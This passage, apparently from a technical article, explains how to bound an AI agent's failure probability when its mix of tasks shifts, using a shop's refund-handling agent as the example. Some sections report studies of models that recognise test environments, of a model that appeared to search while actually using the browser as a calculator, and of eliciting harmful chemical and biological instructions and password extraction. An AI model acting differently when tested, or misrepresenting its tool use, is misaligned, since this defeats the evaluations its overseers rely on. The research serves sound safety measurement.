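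Civil aviation has a similar concept called product service history. DO-178C, the software guidance accepted by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allows developers some credit for it. The amount depends on whether the earlier environment was similar, whether the developer controlled changes to the software and whether users reported problems effectively. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* names "relevant service experience", from the hardware standard DO-254, as the counterpart for aircraft electronics.

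A shop that learns of errors only through complaints would struggle to meet the reporting condition. Controlling changes can also be a problem for agents, because the supplier may update the underlying model. If that happened after task 2,400, only the last 600 tasks are direct evidence about the current version, and the 3/n rule gives a bound of 0.005 instead of 0.001.

Ladkin and Littlewood are stricter than the guidance. They hold that the usual calculation is valid only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones. In their example, a client has about 10⁸ hours of failure-free logs for an operating system. Everything the system receives between start-up and shut-down counts as one input, and a sequence that long will almost certainly never recur. They do not see how anyone could show in practice that the future distribution is identical.

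A customer-service agent can't meet this condition literally either, since no two months of conversations are the same. Grouping tasks into classes makes the calculation possible, but it assumes that differences within a class don't affect the failure probability. Ladkin and Littlewood also require software to give the same output whenever it gets the same input, which many agents don't do. This matters less for the shop's calculation, because if each task has the same chance of failure, independently of the others, the formula (1 − q)ⁿ holds even when part of that chance comes from randomness inside the agent.

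### Measuring how much the mix changes

An assessor who accepts that two sets of conditions will never be identical needs a way to say how different they are. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, propose one for autonomous vehicles. They compare a scenario suite, which is a collection of driving situations for training or testing, with the conditions the vehicle will meet on the road. One of their two measures is the total variation distance:

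D = ½(|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|)

Here aᵢ is the share of category i in the suite, bᵢ is its share in real use, and m is the number of categories. The distance is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

For the shop, a is the recorded mix and b is the proposed one. If large refunds rise from 0.2% to 2% of tasks and the other classes shrink in proportion, D is 0.018. Although this D is small, the same change raised the failure probability tenfold in the earlier illustration. As long as the failure probability within each class stays the same, the overall failure probability can rise by at most D, so the shop's upper bound would go from 0.001 to no more than 0.019.

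Future use is uncertain, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a range of distances. They start with a belief about how common each category is, give it the weight of 5 to 20 observations, and combine it with counts from real use. A wide range is a sign that the assessor needs more data on that use.

In a worked example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, five factors with two values each (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed) produce 32 categories. The test suite has 1,600 scenarios and deliberately includes extra bad weather, night driving and other difficult conditions. They calculate a distance of only 0.001 to 0.005 between the suite and real use, which they take to mean that the suite is highly representative. However, the example appears to use the suite's own counts as the observations of real use, so it largely compares the suite with itself. The published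 sampling weights give a distance of about 0.11 between the suite and the pattern of use assumed at the start. The researchers note that the distributions of test scenarios and real use often come from the same limited data, and that treating them as independent can hide shared biases.

The shop would make this mistake if it forecast next year's requests from its log and then found that the log matched the forecast. Better sources would be the large-refund requests that staff have been handling themselves, or sales figures for expensive goods.

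The categories should also cover combinations of conditions. Large refunds may involve foreign currencies or attached documents more often than small ones do, and comparing each factor on its own would miss this. But ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which leaves an average of about three of the shop's tasks in each.

The distance also doesn't show whether the new tasks are easier or harder. In a 2026 example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, adverse scenarios make up 14% of those a vehicle meets in one city in winter and 9% in summer. A drop like this gives an assessor some reason to believe the vehicle is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, provided the categories include the conditions that make it fail.

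## Recalculating reliability for a new mix of familiar tasks

When the agent has handled every class of task in the new mix before, an assessor can recalculate its reliability from the record. The arithmetic is simple if the assessor knows how often the agent fails in each class. Recalculating is harder with a record like the shop's, which has no failures and only six large refunds.

### Reweighting known failure rates

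To find the overall failure probability Q for a new mix, the assessor keeps each class's failure probability qᵢ in the weighted sum and replaces the class's share pᵢ with its share of the new mix.

OpenAI's figures for its own coding agents show how much the mix can matter. The company published them on 18 November 2026 in a report on how agents speed up its research, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between 1 August and 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks without human help when the work was monitoring training runs for problems. For writing the code that runs finished models for users, the figure was 25%. A team that delegates four monitoring tasks for every serving-code task should therefore expect a success rate of

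0.8 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.68

With the proportions reversed, the rate is

0.2 × 0.79 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.36

The same agents would fail on 32% of the first team's tasks and 64% of the second's.

OpenAI also estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 46% applies to the tasks of that length that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate in October, so a company with different work can't assume it will get the same rate. It is also not an average of the 79% and the 25%, which cover a different period and may include tasks of other lengths.

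The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise from 23% to 46%. If agents always completed 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from 22% to 60% would double the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. An analyst with the success rate for each class of task could remove this effect by applying March's task shares to October's rates.

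Reweighting also carries over any errors in the class rates. The earlier September edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated its method for November's comparison over time. If outcomes are harder to establish for one class of task than for another, excluding uncertain ones could inflate one class's success rate more than the other's. The definition of success matters too, since over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one human intervention.

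An assessor can also keep the mix of tasks fixed and change the agent. OpenAI used the observed distribution of conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on whether people have the same kinds of conversations with the new model.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting applies the same idea to individual tasks. Each task in the log gets a weight w, equal to the new share of its class divided by the old share, and the estimate is the weighted average of the outcomes:

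Q ≈ (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ)/n

Here f is 1 for a task that failed and 0 for one that succeeded. Suppose the shop expects large refunds to rise from 0.2% of tasks to 10.2%, and look-ups to fall from 50% to 40%. Each look-up then has a weight of 0.8, each large refund a weight of 51, and every other task a weight of 1. Together, the six large refunds count as 306 tasks.

The estimate is correct on average but can be far off for any one record. A failed look-up adds 0.0003 to it, and a failed large refund adds 0.017. If the agent gets one large refund in ten wrong on average and everything else right, its true failure probability under the new mix is 0.0102. But with six large refunds in the record, the estimate can only be 0, 0.017, 0.034 and so on, and there is a 53% chance that it will be 0.

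The contribution of class i to the variance of the estimate is

pᵢ²qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/nᵢ

where pᵢ is the new share and nᵢ is the number of recorded tasks. Doubling the share of a class quadruples its contribution, because the shop is relying more heavily on the same few tasks. For an agent that is equally reliable at everything, the total variance is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 3,000 under the old mix and 18,060 under the new one, and the six large refunds account for 15,606 of it. The estimate is then about as precise as one from 3,000²/18,060, or 498, tasks drawn from the new mix. Statisticians call this the effective sample size.

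The correct upper bound for this mix is 0.040. Putting 498 into the 3/n rule gives 0.006, which is much too low. Using 498 is valid only if large refunds are no harder for the agent than look-ups, and the shop doesn't know that. Bishop and Povyakalo criticise an equivalent formula that Wolfgang Ehrenberger proposed in 2013. They report that it gives 0.002 for this mix, but the formula as they print it gives 0.006.

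### The bound for a record without failures

The shop's log contains no failures, so the weighted estimate is zero for every mix, and only an upper bound is informative. Bishop and Povyakalo consider every combination of class failure probabilities that had at least a 5% chance of producing a log with no failures. Their upper bound is the highest overall failure probability that any of these combinations gives under the new mix.

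They simplify the search by using the fact that (1 − q)ⁿ is never greater than e⁻ⁿ𐞥, the exponential of −nq. Every combination they need to consider then satisfies

n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + nₘqₘ ≤ ln(1/0.05) = 2.996

This works like a budget of about 3. Raising a class's failure probability uses up the budget in proportion to nᵢ, the number of recorded tasks, and raises the overall failure probability in proportion to pᵢ, the new share. The worst combination spends the whole budget on the class with the largest ratio of new share to recorded tasks:

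upper bound = (largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/0.05)

| Task class | Tasks recorded | Old share | New share | New share ÷ old share | New share ÷ tasks × 2.996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order look-ups | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| Address changes | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Small refunds | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Cancellations | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 1 | 0.0010 |
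| Large refunds | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 51 | 0.0509 |

The bound is the largest number in the last column, 0.051. If the mix had stayed the same, every number in that column would be 0.001, which is the bound the 3/n rule gives. For any other mix, that bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of new share to old share. This scale factor is 51 here.

The simple formula overstates the bound when the worst class has few tasks. The exact calculation for the shop is

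0.102 × (1 − 0.05^(1/6)) = 0.102 × 0.393 = 0.040

In the worst case, the agent never fails on the other four classes but gets 39% of large refunds wrong, which is the upper bound from the six successes alone. The same record therefore supports a failure probability of at most one in 1,000 under the old mix, but only at most one in 25 under the new one.

The simple formula gives an even more pessimistic bound when a class has only one or two recorded tasks, because assigning the whole budget to that class would require a failure probability above 1. A fuller but still approximate version of Bishop and Povyakalo's budget calculation caps that class's failure probability at 1 and assigns the rest of the budget to the next-worst class. A class with no recorded tasks adds its entire share of the new mix to the bound, so assessors need some other way to estimate its risk.

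Bishop and Povyakalo also describe the scale factor as reducing the number of relevant tasks. Dividing 3,000 by 51 leaves about 59 tasks in the new proportions: all six large refunds, 24 look-ups and 29 others. The remaining successes don't improve the bound. This bound is still tighter than the one from the total variation distance. That distance is 0.1 for this change, so it would only limit the failure probability to 0.101. It doesn't account for the six successful large refunds.

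Changing the mix cannot lower the bound below its original value. A clean record of 3,000 tasks could come from an agent that fails on one task in 1,000 in every class, and that agent's failure probability would be the same for any mix. The shop might reasonably expect fewer failures if large refunds became rarer, but it would need evidence that large refunds are harder than other tasks.

This method covers only records without failures. A cruder method also works for records with failures. It takes a separate upper bound on the failure rate of each of the five classes at 99% confidence, multiplies each bound by that class's share of the new mix, and adds the results. All five bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. For the shop's record, which has no failures, the total is 0.060, compared with 0.040 from the first method. One failure among the small refunds would raise the total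 to 0.061, and one among the large refunds to 0.078.

### Extra tasks that restore the bound

The shop can recover its original bound by adding to the count of large refunds. Bishop and Povyakalo's rule is to multiply the size of the record by the increase in the class's share:

3,000 × 0.1 = 300

With 306 large refunds and no failures, the ratio of new share to recorded tasks is 0.102/306, or 1/3,000, and the bound is again 0.001. An agent that gets one large refund in 100 wrong has only a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure, so the exercise would probably reveal an error rate that high.

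The extra 300 tasks keep the bound at 0.001 only if the share of large refunds is the one that grows. If the share of cancellations grew by ten percentage points instead, the bound would be 0.0023. To keep it at 0.001 whichever class grows by that much, the shop would need 300 more tasks in every class, or 1,500 in all.

A shop with no forecast may still be able to set a ceiling on each class's share. The number of failure-free tasks it needs in each class is then

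(ceiling/target bound) × ln(1/0.05)

With a ceiling of 50% and a target of 0.001, this comes to about 1,500 tasks per class. The shop already has that many look-ups but would need about 4,500 more tasks in the other four classes.

Covering rare classes in advance can take much less testing. In one of Bishop and Povyakalo's examples, a system has 50 very rare classes, and its assessors want 99% confidence that its failure probability is below 0.001. That takes 4,600 tests if the profile is exactly right. Guaranteeing at least five tests for each rare class adds no more than 250 tests and keeps the bound valid as long as none of those classes exceeds about 0.1% of use.

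### Uncertainty about the new mix

The shop's bound of 0.040 is proportional to the forecast share of large refunds. If large refunds turn out to be 20.4% of tasks instead of 10.2%, the bound doubles to 0.080. Forecast errors for very rare classes can raise the bound by a larger factor. Bishop and Povyakalo give the example of a class with an estimated share of one in a million and an uncertainty of one in 10,000, where the bound could rise about a hundredfold.

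Errors in estimating the mix usually matter less when the class failure rates are known. In the OpenAI example, moving one percentage point of the work from monitoring to serving code lowers the success rate by about half a percentage point. In the shop, one extra percentage point of large refunds adds 0.0039 to the bound, about four times the original bound. Musa modelled the effect of changes in the operational profile in 1994, but Bishop and Povyakalo note that the model depends on reliability growth during testing. It therefore doesn't apply directly to systems that nobody expects to fail in the final tests.

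A usage log can provide a range for each share instead of a single figure. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use these limits:

lower limit = m/(M + s)

upper limit = (m + s)/(M + s)

M is the number of tasks in the log, m is the number in the class, and s is the weight of the assessor's prior belief, measured in tasks. Suppose the shop's staff review 200 recent requests of the kind the agent would receive under its wider scope, and 20 are large refunds. With s = 2, the range for the share of large refunds is 9.9% to 10.9%.

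That range reflects uncertainty about the prior but not chance variation in which customers wrote in. A standard 95% confidence interval for 20 out of 200 is much wider, about 6% to 15%. The corresponding bounds on the failure probability are 0.024 and 0.059. An owner who needs a single figure for planning should use the upper bound, 0.059.

Tunctürk and colleagues tested how much an uncertain mix matters in a system where three models read web pages about chemicals and vote on which official hazard statements apply. Assuming that 20% of the chemicals in use would have a single hazard statement and the rest several, they estimated the system's failure probability at between 0.036 and 0.062. When they let the 20% vary between 5% and 35%, the width of that range grew from 0.026 to 0.038. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from limited evidence about the models, and testing them further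 would have narrowed the range more than a better usage log. The shop is in a similar position, since even a perfect forecast of 10.2% leaves its bound at 0.040.

### Borrowing evidence between classes

Bishop and Povyakalo's method does not count the shop's 540 successful small refunds as evidence of reliability on large ones. This is safe, but it may be too cautious if the two tasks are nearly the same. HIP-LLM, a method for assessing language models that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues introduced in November 2025, lets evidence from one class count towards another.

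The assessor first groups related classes into domains. Within a domain, HIP-LLM treats the classes' success probabilities as draws from a common distribution, with one parameter for the average and another for how closely the classes cluster around it. Results from every class update this distribution. The fewer tasks a class has, the more its estimate depends on results from the other classes rather than its own. Finally, the method weights the estimates for classes and domains by their shares of use.

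The assessor can state prior beliefs as ranges, for example that the average success probability is between 0.8 and 0.9, and that this belief should count as much as 30 to 100 observations. HIP-LLM calculates the result across those ranges and reports the highest and lowest values, so readers can see how much the result depends on the prior.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied it to four models, using two sets of coding problems and the two sets of reading questions described earlier. All the coding scores fell between 42% and 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 47% on coding and 87% on reading. The weighted sum gives it a failure probability of 21% if coding makes up 20% of its tasks, and 45% if coding makes up 80%. The researchers had hypothesised that general-purpose models would be less sensitive to the mix than specialised ones. These scores don't test that comparison, but they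 show that a general-purpose model can be very sensitive to the mix.

Tunctürk and colleagues used HIP-LLM for the individual models in their chemicals study, and their results show the effect of the borrowing. GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B each made about 20 attempts at chemicals with a single hazard statement, without any failures. Yet the upper ends of their estimated failure probabilities for this class were 7.6%, 11.5% and 13.7%. These differed because the models failed on 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 attempts at chemicals with several statements.

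The attempts were repeated runs on only nine chemicals. When the researchers counted each chemical once, the upper end of the range for GPT-5-mini's overall failure probability rose from 3.6% to 33.5%. Borrowing evidence from a neighbouring class doesn't solve the problem of related tasks, because that class's tasks may also be related to one another.

If the shop put both kinds of refund in one domain, its 540 small refunds would lower the estimate for large ones. How much would depend on how similar the assessor believes the two classes are, and six successes provide very little evidence about that. Sharing evidence is reasonable if a large refund involves the same steps with a bigger number, but less so if large refunds attract fraud or require extra documents. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also exclude agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools, so the shop could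 use the method only if no conversation leaves anything behind that could affect a later one.

### Rescaling by code execution

With ordinary software, engineers can look at the code to see which earlier tests are relevant to a new kind of use. Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), starts from a single fault that causes a failure with probability λ per test. The chance that it stays hidden for T tests and then causes a failure on the next is

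λ(1 − λ)ᵀ

The probability that a given fault survives T tests and then causes a failure on the next run is always less than 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. Testing has probably already revealed the faults that cause frequent failures, and faults that cause very rare failures add little risk. A program that started with N faults therefore has a failure probability of less than N/(eT) after T tests, provided the programmers fix each fault as soon as it appears.

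Bishop then scales this bound for a new pattern of use. The scale factor is the average ratio of each code segment's new execution rate to its old one, weighted by segment length. For example, a program might have a common opening segment that leads to one of two branches, with all three the same length. If 99% of the tests went down one branch and actual use is evenly split, the ratios are 1, 0.505 and 50, and the average is about 17. If the tests had been evenly split, the factor would be 1 however use was divided between the branches. Bishop and Povyakalo's worst-case rule would give 50 in the first case, because it allows for all the unreliability being in the rarely tested branch. Bishop's average assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault.

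This has no direct counterpart for a neural network. In the standard design, every request uses the same layers and weights, so look-ups and large refunds would have the same execution profile. Bishop's factor would be 1 for any change of mix, yet GPT-4o scored 91% on one set of reading questions and 55% on the other with the same weights. Some newer designs send different inputs through different groups of weights. To apply the method to these designs, an assessor would still have to show that each kind of mistake comes from one group and becomes more common in proportion to how often that group runs. Bishop acknowledged that even in ordinary programs, the failure rate can change when the input values change but the execution rates don't.

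The method can still help with the conventional code around the model. If the shop's payment tool has a separate branch for refunds above a certain amount, that branch has run only six times, and programmers can test it directly.

### Differences within a class

All these calculations assume that a class's failure probability stays the same when its share changes. Tunctürk and colleagues express this condition as a requirement that tasks within a class be interchangeable in difficulty. The shop's six large refunds may have been only slightly above the threshold or come from long-standing customers with simple cases. If the new ones are much larger or more often disputed, the class's failure probability has probably changed. OpenAI's comparison has the same weakness, because the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers delegated in October may have been easier for agents than those delegated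 in March.

Splitting the class makes the assumption more plausible but weakens the bound. Suppose one of the six large refunds came with an attached document, and half of the new ones will come with one. Counting large refunds with and without a document separately raises the exact bound from 0.040 to 0.053.

The classes must also depend on features visible when a task arrives. In the chemicals study, they depended on the number of official hazard statements, which is part of the answer the system is trying to find. Tunctürk and colleagues note that sorting a real usage log would require a substitute, such as molecule size. The shop can see the refund amount and whether there is an attachment, but it can't know at the outset whether the customer is telling the truth.

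With no failures to compare, the shop can look for other signs that tasks within a class differ. It could use the 540 small refunds, which are enough for a useful comparison, to check whether the agent takes more steps, or retries or hands over to staff more often, as refund amounts rise. If these signs are more common near the top of the range, the shop has reason to expect more trouble with large refunds and should put the largest of those in a separate class before recalculating.

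## Estimating the risk from situations the record does not contain

Reweighting works only for classes of task the agent has already handled. Suppose the shop also wants the agent to deal with warranty claims, which staff have always handled. The log contains no warranty claims, so the shop has neither a failure rate to reweight nor a run of successes to put into a formula.

### Two agents with the same record

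Two agents could each complete all 3,000 recorded tasks correctly, even if one would get every warranty claim right and the other would get every one wrong. Either would have produced the shop's log, so nobody can tell from the log which one the shop has.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the same answer:

odds after the record = odds before the record × P(record | first agent)/P(record | second agent)

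The two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Another 3 million familiar tasks would not change them either.

Ordinary mistakes could produce an agent like the second one. The shop's instructions might give an out-of-date warranty period, or the warranty database might arrange the parts of a date differently from the order database. An agent may also behave differently when more money is at stake.

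*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the argument formally for tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The result assumes that the possible models include some that behave the same in every situation the testers observed but differently in others. To conclude anything about warranty claims, the shop has to narrow the range of possible models with a premise from outside the record.

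The shop might argue from similarity that a warranty claim is just a small refund with an extra date to check, so the 540 successful small refunds are relevant. It might know that the payment system rejects any payout without a matching order, so the agent can't refund someone who never bought anything, however badly it behaves. Or it might have a prior belief that the agent will handle warranty claims well, perhaps because the same agent has done so at other shops. Any of these premises could be wrong, as the Ariane 5 engineers' assumption about their variables was, and the shop can't test them by recording more successful order look-ups.

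### The bound for a class with no recorded tasks

Suppose warranty claims will make up 5% of the agent's work, and the old classes shrink in proportion to fill the other 95%. Bishop and Povyakalo's method counts the whole share of an untried class as failures, so the upper bound at 95% confidence is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051

A longer record of familiar tasks can reduce only the second term:

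| Tasks completed without a failure | Upper bound for the new mix |
|---|---|
| 3,000 familiar tasks | 5.1% |
| 300,000 familiar tasks | 5.0% |
| 3,000 familiar tasks and 59 warranty claims | 0.25% |
| 3,000 familiar tasks and 150 warranty claims | 0.10% |

Fifty-nine successful warranty claims lower the bound about twentyfold, while another 297,000 familiar tasks hardly change it. The bound would also fall if the shop were certain that the agent gets no more than one warranty claim in ten wrong. It would then be 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.6%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the assumption, so the shop should be able to justify it.

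The shop could get its 59 or 150 claims by running the agent on old ones from the staff's files in a test environment. Real claims are better than invented ones, partly because models can often recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. When the researchers replayed real conversations, the rate was close to that for real use. An agent that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but one that does could pass every test and still fail with customers.

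### Estimating how often new kinds of task appear

The shop knows that warranty claims are coming. Other new situations arrive unannounced, such as a customer who paid partly by gift card and partly in a foreign currency. The log can't show how the agent would handle these, but it can show roughly how often to expect them, as long as the mix of requests stays the same. The Good-Turing estimate is

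chance that the next task is of an unseen kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once)/(tasks seen)

Suppose the shop sorts its 3,000 tasks into narrow kinds, by request, payment method and type of attachment, and finds 12 kinds that occurred only once. The estimate is 12/3,000, or 0.004. In the next 1,000 tasks, the shop should expect about four tasks of kinds not in its log.

This works because, if requests keep coming from the same source, the next task should be new about as often as a logged task is new relative to the rest of the log. Of the 3,000 logged tasks, 12 have no other task of the same kind among the remaining 2,999, so the estimated chance is 12 in 3,000. For a log of n tasks, a kind with probability p contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the estimate on average and p(1 − p)ⁿ to the true chance. The two are almost equal when p is small, and the estimate is slightly too high on average.

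The count of 12 is subject to chance. A standard interval for it runs from about 6 to 21, which would put the estimate roughly between 0.2% and 0.7%. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) cites a proof that the method's mean squared error is always below 1/n. For 3,000 tasks, that bound would allow a typical error of up to 1.8 percentage points, more than four times the shop's estimate, so the bound is useful only for much longer logs.

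The estimate also depends on how the shop divides tasks into kinds. With its five broad classes, the estimate would be zero, because no class occurred just once. If the shop treated every differently worded message as a new kind, nearly every task would be unique and the estimate would be close to 1. The kinds should reflect differences that could plausibly affect whether the agent succeeds.

The shop should not add the 0.004 to its original bound of 0.001. If the mix of tasks stays the same, the 3,000 tasks were a fair sample of what customers ask for, including rare requests, so the bound already covers kinds of task that did not come up. The 0.004 estimate is more useful for planning, because four unfamiliar tasks in 1,000 are few enough to pass to staff, if the shop's software can recognise them when they arrive.

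### Residual risk in software testing

Böhme applied the Good-Turing estimate to fuzzing, a way of testing software in which a program generates large numbers of inputs and watches for crashes. He compared it to a survey of wildlife, with each input as an observation and each part of the code it reaches as a species. A tester who has found no bugs still wants to know the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input will reveal one. A new bug counts as a discovery, so this risk can't exceed the probability of discovering something new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate therefore gives testers an upper limit on the risk, and that they can project how the limit would change with further testing.

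The limit can be far too high, because one input may reach many new parts of the code at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run of a program enters a rarely used branch and raises the number of parts seen only once from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate jumps to 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such part. There are three such runs, so their estimate is 3/100, or 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

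The shop should count unusual tasks the same way. If a single customer writes in Portuguese, pays by gift card and attaches a video, and nobody else has done any of these things, that is one unusual task, not three. But the upper limit on residual risk is less useful for an agent than for ordinary software, because an agent can fail on a kind of request it handled correctly the day before. The chance of meeting a new kind of request limits only the risk from new kinds.

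### When the mix of requests changes

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next task comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Many modern fuzzers break this assumption by learning which inputs reach new code and generating more like them, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the run. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme and Liyanage (2021) warn that an engineer who relies on the standard estimate to decide when to stop is "vastly misled". The test might have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk.

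Widening an agent's scope also raises the chance that its next task is of an unseen kind. Once warranty claims make up 5% of the work, that chance is about 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.004, or 0.054. The estimate from the old log is still 0.004, because the log doesn't reflect the owner's decision to add warranty claims.

The shop can fix this by logging the new requests before the agent handles them. Suppose it logs 400 requests like those the agent would receive under its wider scope, while staff still handle the new kinds. Of these, 32 are of kinds missing from the agent's record, so about 8% of the proposed work would be unfamiliar to the agent. The shop can test the agent on those 32. Six of them were the only request of their kind among the 400, so even after that test, the chance that the next request will be of a kind in neither the agent's record nor the new log is about 6/400, or 1.5%.

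Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did something similar on a much larger scale, using about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four releases. To predict how a new model would behave, they cut each earlier conversation off after one of the user's messages, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the replies that showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared these predictions with the rates in real use.

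Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, in only 11 of the 20 categories were the forecasts more accurate than assuming no change, but they did better where rates had changed substantially, beating that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had moved by at least half. The largest error was 21-fold. The researchers expected the model to use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search in 1.7 replies per 100,000, and found that it did so in 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live product. With a perfect test environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A shop that replays old warranty claims should therefore take as much care over the realism of its tools as over its choice of claims.

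Older logs give less accurate estimates. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They also warn that old conversations may not reveal failures that depend on a new model's abilities. The shop's old log could also miss failures, because customers may ask different things of an agent that pays out at once than they asked of staff who took a week. Some of those requests, including fraudulent ones, will appear only after the change.

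### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

Replaying real requests misses failures that are too rare for the sample. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from near misses.

A log usually records one attempt at each task, and an agent that succeeds once may still have a considerable chance of failing if it tries again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests that they should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When it was sampled 10,000 times on each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

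Jones and colleagues call the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure this for each query in a test set, and then ask how high the highest value would be in a much larger set. The forecast starts by converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries. The line implies that −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

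For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.000001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.0001. From the first to the second, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Reducing it by a third twice more gives 6.1 and then 4.1. The forecast is an elicitation probability of about 0.002 for the riskiest query in 10,000, and 0.017 for the riskiest in 100,000. A model that almost never fails on any query in the test would, in use, be likely to meet a query that makes it fail about once in 60 attempts.

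Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced, with generated queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability, compared with 72% across all the test sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a factor of 1,000 or more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

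All of these forecasts assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, but they note that attackers adapt and that people use models in new settings.

Even when the source of queries stays the same, a small sample can lack a rare kind that matters. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to real user messages labeled toxic in WildChat and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In another experiment, they built a set of attempts to extract a password, in which 0.32% of the prompts came from an especially effective kind of attack. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment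 of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the forecast extends a line fitted only to milder prompts and doesn't account for the more effective attack.

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that improving the forecasting method can't solve this if a model's results on common inputs carry little information about its results on rare ones. They instead trained the models so that the worst failures would follow the line more closely. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. However, the training needs a large set of tasks that includes the rare kinds, and the shop's record doesn't contain one. They also proved that two distributions of inputs can be almost identical overall and still have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough. Similarity between the old and new mixes of tasks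 is therefore little protection against rare, severe failures.

Angell and colleagues found a way to measure near misses with fewer samples. They sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a measurement for one customer's wording may not apply to the next customer's. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which a shop that rents its model from a supplier wouldn't normally have.

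*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only the model's answers. The researchers start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour, generate variations on them and repeat. After three rounds that each keep the top tenth, the remaining prompts represent about one in 1,000 of the original distribution. The researchers used this method to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompt distribution. The researchers construct these distributions artificially, and they say the figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

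The shop could do something similar by running its six large refunds 100 times each in a test environment. If one of them failed in three of its 100 runs, the shop would have found a weakness in handling a request that its log records as a success. Six hundred clean runs would be reassuring about those six requests, but they wouldn't test any others.

### Many familiar tasks at once: the San Francisco power cut

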